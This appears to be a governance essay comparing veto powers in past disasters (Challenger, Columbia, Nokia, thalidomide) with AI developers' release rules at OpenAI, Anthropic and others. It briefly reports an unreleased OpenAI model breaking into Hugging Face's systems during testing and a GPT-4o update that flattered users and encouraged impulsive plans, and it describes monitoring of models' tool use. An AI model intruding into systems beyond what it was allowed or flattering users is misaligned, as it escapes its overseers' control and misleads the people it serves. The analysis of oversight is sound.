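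They concluded that Nokia's top managers feared competitors and shareholders, and so pressed their subordinates to deliver new phones quickly. Middle managers were more afraid of their superiors, some of whom had a reputation for shouting at people who brought bad news. They therefore said too little about the problems with Symbian, the company's ageing operating system, and promised more than they could deliver. Top managers believed the promises and kept asking for more phones, and the company neglected the long work of building better software.

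In this account, top managers could have changed course without anyone vetoing it, but they didn't know how badly they needed to. Giving the software engineers a veto would have helped only if they had been willing to explain why they were using it. Similarly, an AI developer's safety group could have an unquestioned right to stop a release and still approve a dangerous model because a frightened tester left a failure out of the report.

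The interviews took place after Nokia had lost, when people may have remembered more fear and more unheeded warnings than there were. Other explanations are plausible. Doz and Wilson, in their book *Ringtone*, put more weight on a 2004 reorganisation, after which product units competed for shared resources and decisions slowed. If they are right, practical vetoes did contribute. Apple might also have won even if Nokia's managers had been candid, because it had far more experience writing software.

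### Proving that a launch is dangerous

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its booster rockets had failed because cold weather stiffened the rubber rings that sealed it. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned about this the night before.

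In a telephone conference with NASA, Thiokol at first advised against launching below 12°C (53°F), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged the evidence. One said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol had a practical veto.

Thiokol asked for a private discussion, which lasted about half an hour. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers present then agreed to recommend the launch, although engineers still objected. Thiokol acted as a single veto player, and its managers decided its position. The NASA officials who gave final approval did not know about the dispute, and nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the conference.

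Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. Normally, contractors had to show that a launch was safe. This reversal of the default can matter more than who has a veto. Suppose a company releases a model only if the evidence suggests it is at least 90% likely to be safe. A model that is 60% likely to be safe is not released. If objectors must instead show that a model is at least 90% likely to be unsafe, the company releases the same model and any other with more than a 10% chance of being safe.

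In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) disputes the view that managers knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. Earlier flights had returned with damaged seals. Each time, engineers and managers examined the damage and judged the risk acceptable, until damage that the design had never allowed for seemed normal to them. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers' charts on the night before the launch were also weak by NASA's usual standards, so the managers who rejected them could believe they were following the rules. The written requirements had stayed the same but came to mean less in practice, which resembles drift.

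Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. The damage destroyed the shuttle when it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked three times for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain any. The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the engineers again had to prove that there was danger, but they could not get the images they needed for that proof without proving the danger first.

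The board concluded that NASA's organisation contributed as much to the accident as the foam did. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and decide on every waiver (permission to fly without meeting a requirement). NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Previously, the shuttle programme's managers could relax a requirement that would have delayed their own launch.

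NASA created such an authority under its chief engineer and later divided it between engineering, safety and medical officials. In June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might break off again. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials recorded their objection but did not appeal, because they agreed that the crew could shelter there. *Discovery* flew in July and returned safely.

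Their votes were therefore advice to the administrator, even though each official had independent authority over technical requirements. The procedure was still better than in 1986, because the person who made the decision knew about the objection, answered it and took responsibility in public. One safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right about the risk.

Some of NASA's other checks do work as vetoes. Before a rocket launches, someone asks each station in turn whether it is ready, and one "no-go" holds the launch (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*). The paper also describes a separate NASA team, with its own managers, budget and technical staff, that checks software whose failure could endanger astronauts. By this standard, a company's safety group is not fully independent if the product group sets its budget, even if the release policy gives it a veto.

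### Toyota's line-stop cord

Workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord when they notice a problem. A signal shows where the problem is, and a team leader comes to help. If they fix it before the car reaches the end of that work station, the line keeps moving. Otherwise that section stops until they have dealt with it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that nobody may punish a worker for pulling the cord.

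The arrangement encourages people to act on slight doubts. Suppose a fault that reaches a customer does 100 units of harm, and pulling the cord does the company 1 unit of harm. A worker should then pull it whenever a fault is more than 1% likely. If every pull stopped the whole factory and did 50 units of harm, the worker should wait until a fault was more than 50% likely. A worker who expected a reprimand might wait even longer.

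A joint venture between Toyota and General Motors provides some evidence that the system can work outside Japan. In 1984, the companies reopened a closed General Motors plant in Fremont, California, and hired many of the same workers, who could now stop the line. The plant's quality soon ranked among the best at General Motors. But the new managers also changed the training, organised workers into teams and offered greater job security, so the improvement can't be credited to the cord alone.

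An AI developer could use a similar stop while it releases a model in stages. Any tester could pause the expansion from 1% of customers to 10%, and a named engineer would have to respond within an hour. The time limit would help prevent a war of attrition. The company would also have to decide what happens if the hour passes without agreement. If the expansion resumes automatically, the tester can only delay it, but if it stays paused until the safety group is satisfied, that group has a veto that any tester can trigger.

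The cord is less suitable for deciding whether to release a model. Finding out whether a model has a dangerous ability may take weeks, whereas a team leader can often see a loose bolt and tighten it within a minute. Unlike a defective car, a model also cannot be recalled once other people have copied it.

Counting stops is a poor way to judge such a system. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that frequent stops may mean either that supervisors are vigilant or that earlier work was poor. They think the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them is more informative. They argue for this measure but do not test it, and three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions.

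### Successful and harmful refusals

Researchers study *Challenger*, *Columbia* and Nokia because they ended badly. *Challenger* alone is enough to show that a group with a veto can give it up under pressure. But these cases cannot show how often warnings are right, because nobody investigates every warning that managers ignored without harm. The *Columbia* board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images, and nearly all of those shuttles had landed safely.

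Suppose a company has released 200 models and overruled safety objections to 40 of them. Two releases did serious harm, and both were among those 40. An inquiry into only those two would find that managers had overruled a warning each time, but it would miss the 38 disputed releases that did no serious harm. The warnings were still useful, because 5% of the disputed releases did serious harm and none of the other 160 did. But whether the company should have stopped all 40 depends on how much harm the two failures did and how much good the other 38 did.

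Successful vetoes leave less evidence, because the accident never happens. In February 2009, NASA postponed a flight of *Discovery* by about a month because a piece of a valve had broken off on the previous shuttle mission. The shuttle flew safely after engineers did more tests, but nobody can know whether it would also have been safe in February.

The drug thalidomide is a clearer case because other countries allowed it. In 1960, a company applied to sell it in the United States. Under the law at the time, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete. Each time, the company had to submit more information and the 60 days began again. Doctors elsewhere then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but very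 few in the United States, where only trial patients had taken it. In 1962, Congress changed the default so that a new drug could go on sale only after the FDA approved it.

Kelsey first refused to approve thalidomide because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate, before she knew about the birth defects. She later became concerned about reports of nerve damage. Her refusals worked because the company had to supply the missing evidence, whereas at NASA that burden fell on the engineers who raised doubts.

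The same power can keep useful drugs from patients. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They calculated that this was much too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment. The best figure there was between about 24% and 28%. The standard was somewhat too lax for prostate cancer, which is less deadly and for which the best figure was between 1.2% and 1.5%.

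## Who can stop a release under AI developers' written rules

Staff who object to the release of an AI model usually have to rely on a policy that their employer wrote and can change. Their power depends on who must approve a release and who must approve changes to the policy. By contrast, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, could keep thalidomide off the American market because a statute let the agency refuse it, and the company that wanted to sell the drug could not rewrite the statute.

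### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs how the company handles models that could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds in each area. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

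Before a release, staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company. If the SAG finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it also reviews a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

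The SAG is therefore an advisory group that depends on leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The SAG can't delay a release by failing to report, because leadership may decide without it. OpenAI wrote into the framework that the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The SAG has more control earlier, when it decides unclear cases about whether the framework covers a model. A mistake there could matter more than a mistaken recommendation, since a model outside the framework gets no such review.

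OpenAI promises not to release a High-threshold model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the chief executive decides what is sufficient. If the SAG thinks the safeguards are too weak and the chief executive disagrees, OpenAI can release the model without breaking the procedure. The disagreement would at least be recorded, because OpenAI documents the SAG's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. Like the NASA officials who voted against launching *Discovery* in 2006, the SAG can object but can't block the release.

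OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards or stop a release. OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, and *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. It now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review leadership's decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

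OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a veto player, but a release doesn't need its signature. Under OpenAI's framework, a release goes ahead unless the committee or the board intervenes. Suppose the committee would object to ten releases but learns of the problem in time for only eight. It would stop those eight. If every release needed its signature, and it refused to sign anything it had not examined, it would stop all ten, but it would also delay every harmless model it had not yet reached. After a release, OpenAI can still withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but a company that has let others download a model can't reverse the decision.

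Nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the board of the company it controls. Directors who want five weeks of testing when they sit on the company's board will probably want the same on the Foundation's. The Foundation's veto then blocks nothing that the company's board would not already block, so absorption applies and the two boards count as one veto player.

Absorption depends on what people want, and the same person may want different things in different roles. A Foundation director serves a charitable mission, while a company director normally has to consider shareholders as well. OpenAI narrowed that difference in October 2025, when it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that company directors would consider only the mission in matters of safety and security. Because the boards overlap, the second board therefore adds only a weak check on safety. The SSC adds more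 if it includes people who sit only on the Foundation's board, but if it decides by majority and most of its members sit on both boards, a single Foundation-only member can object and still be outvoted.

All these bodies also depend on staff to produce the evidence. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputed this, saying the team still existed. If a company did break up such a team, its advisory group would keep all its formal rights but have less evidence on which to base its advice.

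### Two approvals at Anthropic, and sometimes four

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, organises its decisions around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), company experts draft each report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans that depend on it can go ahead. The officer also approves relevant decisions to develop or release models.

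If both people must agree, each is a veto player. But the policy's governance section has no rules for settling a disagreement between them or for who appoints or dismisses the RSO. If the chief executive can replace the RSO, the RSO's veto is only the kind of promise that Baker, Gibbons and Murphy described.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) also has several roles that can conflict. The same person proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions under it, interprets it, monitors whether the work has enough resources and receives reports of violations. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff report to another executive instead, or to a board member if the complaint is about the RSO.

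The two executives decide on an ordinary Risk Report. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, afterwards. But the board and the Trust must also approve the report in advance if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks. This raises the number of veto players from two to four.

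The extra approvals apply where they are most useful, because any developer under commercial pressure will find the marginal-risk argument attractive. But they depend on someone deciding that the argument played a major role, and the people who write and approve the report have the most influence over how it presents the case. They could avoid two vetoes by presenting the argument as a minor point, much as the invented company's product group could avoid one by calling a release a "preview". Anthropic does share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who might notice. All four approvers also read the same report, so if its tests missed a danger, the two extra approvals may add little protection.

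OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, and no additional person or group has to approve the change. It must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions limit what leadership may decide, but leadership judges whether it has met them, and the board can reverse its decision.

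According to Anthropic's public record of changes (2026), an April 2026 revision let the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also arrange a review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outsider would need to judge the risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each trigger this requirement by judging that the report leaves out too much, even if the other three do not want a review.

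The reviewers are advisers who can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a release. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, which may be after the company has acted.

At Anthropic, one share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the Trust elects (Fortune, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure*, 2026). Public shareholders therefore can't impose a looser or stricter policy against the founders' wishes. Neither the founders' vote nor the Trust's power over the board works quickly enough to decide most releases. The Trust would have to replace directors and wait for the new board to act, and by then the model might have been in use for months. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a co-founder, so the founders'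 vote may add little to the veto he already has.

### Five developers compared

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta gave less detail in the frameworks they published in 2025. If a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds, an "appropriate" governance body must accept its safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before general release. The February 2025 version of the company's framework listed three internal councils as examples of such bodies, but did not commit the company to consulting all three. Microsoft leaves the decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme or people they choose. At Meta, a leadership team decides after research and product staff have reviewed the remaining risk.

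| Developer and decision | Who advises | Who must agree | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, release | SAG | Chief executive or a delegate | SSC and the Foundation's board |
| Anthropic, ordinary Risk Report | Internal experts | Chief executive and RSO | Board, through its authority over the chief executive |
| Anthropic, report relying on marginal risk | Internal experts | Chief executive, RSO, board and Trust | Already included |
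| Google DeepMind, 2025 rules | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | Not specified |
| Microsoft, 2025 rules | Staff who assess the model | Executives responsible for AI governance, or delegates | Not specified |
| Meta, 2025 rules | Research, product and other reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified |

None of these companies gives its safety researchers, as a group, a veto over releases. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one person and may answer to the chief executive. In four of the five companies, executives can approve an ordinary release without the agreement of anyone outside management. At Google DeepMind, whether they can do so depends on which body the company considers appropriate. The companies mostly resemble Eisenhardt's fast firms, where people argued and the chief executive then decided. Under the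 written rules, long stalemates should be rare, but a chief executive who wrongly decides to release a model would face few obstacles.

The table also shows why counting committees is misleading. Google DeepMind's three councils could be three veto players if all had to agree to a release, or one if any of them could approve it, and their names don't show which rule applies.

### What California and the European Union require

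California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer reviews risks before deciding on a release, and what internal governance ensures that staff carry it out. Developers that materially change their framework must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

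SB 53 doesn't require a company to give anyone a veto. A developer could leave every decision to its chief executive and still comply, provided it described that arrangement honestly. But once a company has published a rule that a committee must approve each release, ignoring the committee may break the law. The company can still abolish the committee's veto by publishing a new framework with a justification.

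The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, a board or similar body oversees the risks, managers are responsible for handling them, someone such as a chief risk officer supports and monitors those managers, and internal or external auditors check that the system works. The person who monitors the managers should not also run the business activities that create the risk. Developers who sign the Code commit to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. As in California, the chief executive can still make that judgement.

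In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It makes OpenAI OpCo responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland responsible in the EU, where the Irish company's directors oversee the risks. The document does not explicitly give those directors the right to block a release. If they had that right, Europe would have its own veto player, who could keep a model out of that market without stopping its release elsewhere.

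Before a release, OpenAI must also write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. This gives objectors something specific to cite if conditions change.

Adopting a written framework does not necessarily change who holds power in a company. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, released a sample framework based mainly on the EU Code, with placeholders for companies to fill in. A developer could adopt much of its language and leave the same executive in charge of every decision.

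### Who can change the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have different procedures for changing their rules.

| Document | Who can propose a change | Who decides | Who else has a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No stated limit | Leadership | SAG advises, and the board can reverse the decision |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | SAG, executives and five other senior officers | The legal department runs the process | SSC and the Irish board receive material changes for oversight |
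| Anthropic's RSP | Chief executive and RSO | Board | Trust gives advice |

The two people who approve releases at Anthropic also set the agenda for changes to its policy. The board can refuse their proposal, but the policy provides no way for anyone else to put an alternative before it. The Trust only advises on these changes, although some Risk Reports need its approval. If the executives and the board wanted to remove that requirement, the Trust could object but not block the change. Its best protection is its power to choose most of the directors who would vote on the change.

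Anthropic issued nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in less than five months of 2026. Some, including the April 2026 revision, strengthened outside checks, while others made compliance easier. In October 2024, after finishing one set of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval encouraged rushed and poorer testing. In May 2025, the month it first applied a stricter security standard, it narrowed the range of insiders against whom the standard required it to protect its models.

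There may have been good reasons for both changes, but a company about to miss a requirement has an obvious incentive to conclude that the requirement was badly written. A veto held by someone without that incentive is more valuable over changes to the policy than over any single release.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to have matching safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), if a model reached a given level of ability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

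A version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* before 3.0 already allowed the company to use temporary measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level while it prepared the full safeguards for ASL-3. A pause was the implied last resort if no such measure was sufficient.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures moved into the second group, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow them alone. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

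- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
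- One company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. A study by the research organisation RAND had judged its highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily. It rejected this option because loose definitions would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

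The old rule had another weakness, which Anthropic's announcement does not mention. When crossing a threshold could lead to a long pause, everyone who wanted to continue had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Suppose the evidence makes a crossing 60% likely. The company can install the required safeguards as a precaution if that takes a few engineers a month, but if the safeguards require a pause of unknown length, it will be tempted to wait until it is nearly certain.

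Anthropic's record fits the first half of this argument. It adopted the ASL-3 safeguards before it was sure they were necessary, and found their effect on the business reasonable. There is less evidence for the second half. Two weeks before version 3.0, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would have required. This shows that the decision relied heavily on judgement, but not that anyone distorted that judgement to avoid a pause.

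The new policy creates a different problem, because its duty to delay is narrow. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but the duty ends if it stops believing it has a significant lead. If the company is unsure how far ahead it is, it has no duty to wait, so anyone who wants to invoke the rule must, like the *Challenger* engineers, prove something that may be impossible to know in time.

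Every developer can also make the same argument about its competitors. If four companies would each pause only when the others did, all four might continue even if they would all prefer a general halt. Anthropic acknowledges this collective action problem and hopes that regulation will solve it. It says it remains free to pause and would strongly consider doing so in other circumstances. This preserves the chief executive's discretion but gives someone who objects to a release no rule to rely on.

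Defenders can reply that a promise the company would break under pressure protects nobody, and that a smaller, honest promise is better. The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish its view of the absolute risk, even when it thinks its own contribution is small. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how likely the company was to keep the old promise, which nobody can now observe.

Drift describes these events poorly, because no veto kept an outdated rule in place. Changing circumstances threatened to make the old policy stricter in effect, but the people with the power to change it did so before it required a pause.

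The agenda-setter model fits better. As with the earlier sixteen-week testing rule, a policy that might require an indefinite pause could lead a board to accept almost any reasonable replacement. This would give more power to the executives who wrote the replacement. This is only a possible explanation, because the public documents do not show what the directors wanted. A strict rule may be more likely to last if it states what happens when the company can't meet it, such as a three-month pause followed by a vote of the board and the Trust.

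### OpenAI's unfinished revision

OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework much less often. It published the first version in December 2023 and the second in April 2025, then left it unchanged for sixteen months. The second version openly left the safeguards for the Critical threshold unspecified. If a model reached that threshold, OpenAI was to halt its development until the company had specified what safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached it.

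OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing.

Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company had paused two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Much other work on Astra and cybersecurity also remained paused until it could meet a tougher security standard.

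On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model. The announcement described stronger safeguards but still referred readers to the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. OpenAI had not published the update that was supposed to come first. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, described the company's safeguards from training to release, again without presenting a new edition of the Preparedness Framework.

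Vetoes probably did not cause the delay. Leadership could change the framework after hearing the SAG, without any other group's consent. There may have been a practical veto, for example if two teams disagreed about the Critical standard and the chief executive would not choose between them, but there is no public evidence of one. Inferring a veto from the delay alone would be the circular reasoning that Ganghof criticised.

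There are simpler explanations. It is hard to specify safeguards against abilities that no model has yet shown, and the framework set no deadline for specifying them. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but only to "potentially update" it. OpenAI was also surprised by its own models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model that broke into Hugging Face was running without the new monitoring because the company had underestimated it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A rule that applies only when staff recognise a danger gives no protection if they miss it, however many people hold vetoes.

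OpenAI's practice changed faster than its framework. From 7 August, new monitoring applied whenever Astra used tools, and OpenAI also made it compulsory for a major type of training on its most capable models. The system checks every token (a word or piece of a word) and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing power required. A chief executive who needs nobody's consent can introduce such a measure within days, and can withdraw it just as quickly unless the company makes it part of a rule that somebody else can defend.

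Revising a rule during an emergency also strengthens the agenda setter, as in Callander and Martin's model of decay. Everybody agrees that the old version needs repair, and the people drafting the new one know which AI model is waiting for approval. OpenAI could have reduced the agenda setter's advantage by writing the Critical standard in 2025, before anyone knew which model it would delay.

### Proposals for stronger stop powers

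The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, so a committee that votes only on releases would have had no vote on that testing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) proposed an oversight board for internal deployment, the use of new models inside the company that built them. Anthropic's Risk Reports already cover some internal models, but the company may review a decision to use a model only after the model has been running for months. A board could require approval before that use begins.

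However, internal uses far outnumber releases, and a board that had to approve each internal use would recreate the chain of clearances in Oakland. The board could instead approve whole categories. For example, it might let researchers run any new model that has no internet access and is monitored, but require them to get its consent for exceptions. It would then spend its time on the few cases in which a mistake could reach the outside world.

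OpenAI proposes that developers should have to produce a safety case, a form of structured safety documentation, before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (rewarding successful behaviour) on a frontier model. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue, so missing evidence would stop the work, unlike on the night before *Challenger*'s launch. The effect would still depend on who could reject the documentation. If the team that wants to continue training also judges its own safety case, the requirement may only add paperwork.

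Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each important decision have a named owner and that organisations test whether their stop powers work. A named owner prevents the volunteer's dilemma, in which each objector waits for another to act. Testing matters because a stop usually depends on several steps. Suppose a tester must notice the fault, report it, reach the decision owner in time and find an engineer who can halt the release. If each step works nine times out of ten, the stop succeeds only about 66% of the time, even though the written policy gives the owner an absolute veto.

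A company could find the weak step by planting a false warning before a minor release and timing the response. This would also show whether anyone punishes the person who raises the alarm. In April 2025, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous attempts to defeat its safeguards. Those attempts can show whether a safeguard fails, but they do not test whether the company stops a release when someone reports the failure.

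However good a developer's procedures are, its chief executive or board can repeal them. Anthropic recommends that, across the industry, third parties decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. In the meantime, standards bodies and auditors could do this under voluntary agreements. A company can leave a voluntary agreement, so only a legal requirement would give the outside body a veto that the company could not remove. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) likewise treats the risk of losing control of a model as depending partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back.

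An outside veto would apply to all developers under the same law, which would weaken the argument that a careful company only falls behind by waiting. It would also have the same difficulties as the FDA. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge models that change every few months, and it would sometimes refuse a safe one. A single standard could be too strict for a model that helps people write software and too lax for one that can break into well-protected systems, much as the FDA's usual standard did not suit every cancer drug.

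## What recorded AI release decisions show

Under AI developers' written rules, the chief executive usually has the last word on a release. The public record covers about ten decisions in which somebody objected, most of them at OpenAI. Often the objectors lost the argument. Some decisions ended in a deliberate refusal or a delay, and in at least one, someone bypassed an approval that the rules required.

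### Releases without the required approval

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. Microsoft nevertheless tested the then-unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by *The New Yorker*, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test.

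The board had a formal veto, and by default the model stayed off the market. But Microsoft had both the model and the search engine, so it could run the test without anyone else's approval. OpenAI could have protected the veto by withholding the model from Microsoft until the board had approved its use.

OpenAI's directors could not defend the veto either. The chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the test at a board meeting, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, adds that Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Another director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. Directors who depend on the chief executive to report a safety board's decisions may not know when someone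 has ignored one.

At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Musk's lawyer alleged another bypass. He said Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that an expert on non-profit governance, paid by Musk's side, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. The expert was answering a hypothetical question, so the testimony does not show that the review was missing. Deciding that a model needs no review has the same effect as overruling the reviewers, except that there is no record of an objection.

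### Objections that lost

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after compressing its safety tests into one week. Sources told *The Washington Post*, in accounts summarised by Futurism, that employees had protested that this was too short. One source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team said rehearsals had left enough time to finish the tests, but that the team had afterwards said, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI denied cutting corners.

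OpenAI ran the tests rather than bypassing them, but the staff who wanted more time could not block the launch. It would go ahead on the planned date unless they persuaded leadership to move it, much as engineers at NASA had to prove that a launch was dangerous. A rule that requires testing but sets no minimum length for it does little to stop a fixed launch date from cutting the testing short.

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that an update to GPT-4o behaved slightly oddly. OpenAI released it because it scored well on automated tests and users in a comparison seemed to like it. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that none of its pre-release tests had tracked this kind of flattery. The testers who noticed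 something therefore had no test result to support their impression, and more reviewers reading the same scores would have missed the fault too.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules, promising to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the scores looked good. This gave testers' doubts more weight but not a veto, because the people who had approved the update would still judge whether a doubt was serious enough to block a launch.

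Many groups may also sign off on a decision without any of them objecting. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal chatbot guidelines, a document of more than 200 pages, allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

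If four reviewers each have an independent one-in-five chance of passing an unacceptable rule, all four will pass it about once in 625 times. But if a long draft contains 100 such rules, at least one will get past all four reviewers about 15% of the time. The reviewers were probably not independent. Each may have assumed that another department had read the section on children, or all of them may have wanted engaging chatbots. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, or whether any of the four could have blocked the document alone. Meta's critics learned of the case because the review failed, so it does not show how often such reviews work.

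### Delays by OpenAI's board committee

The best evidence of a working veto comes from the Musk trial. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that many other times the committee had also delayed a model by asking for information before its final review, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the transcript.

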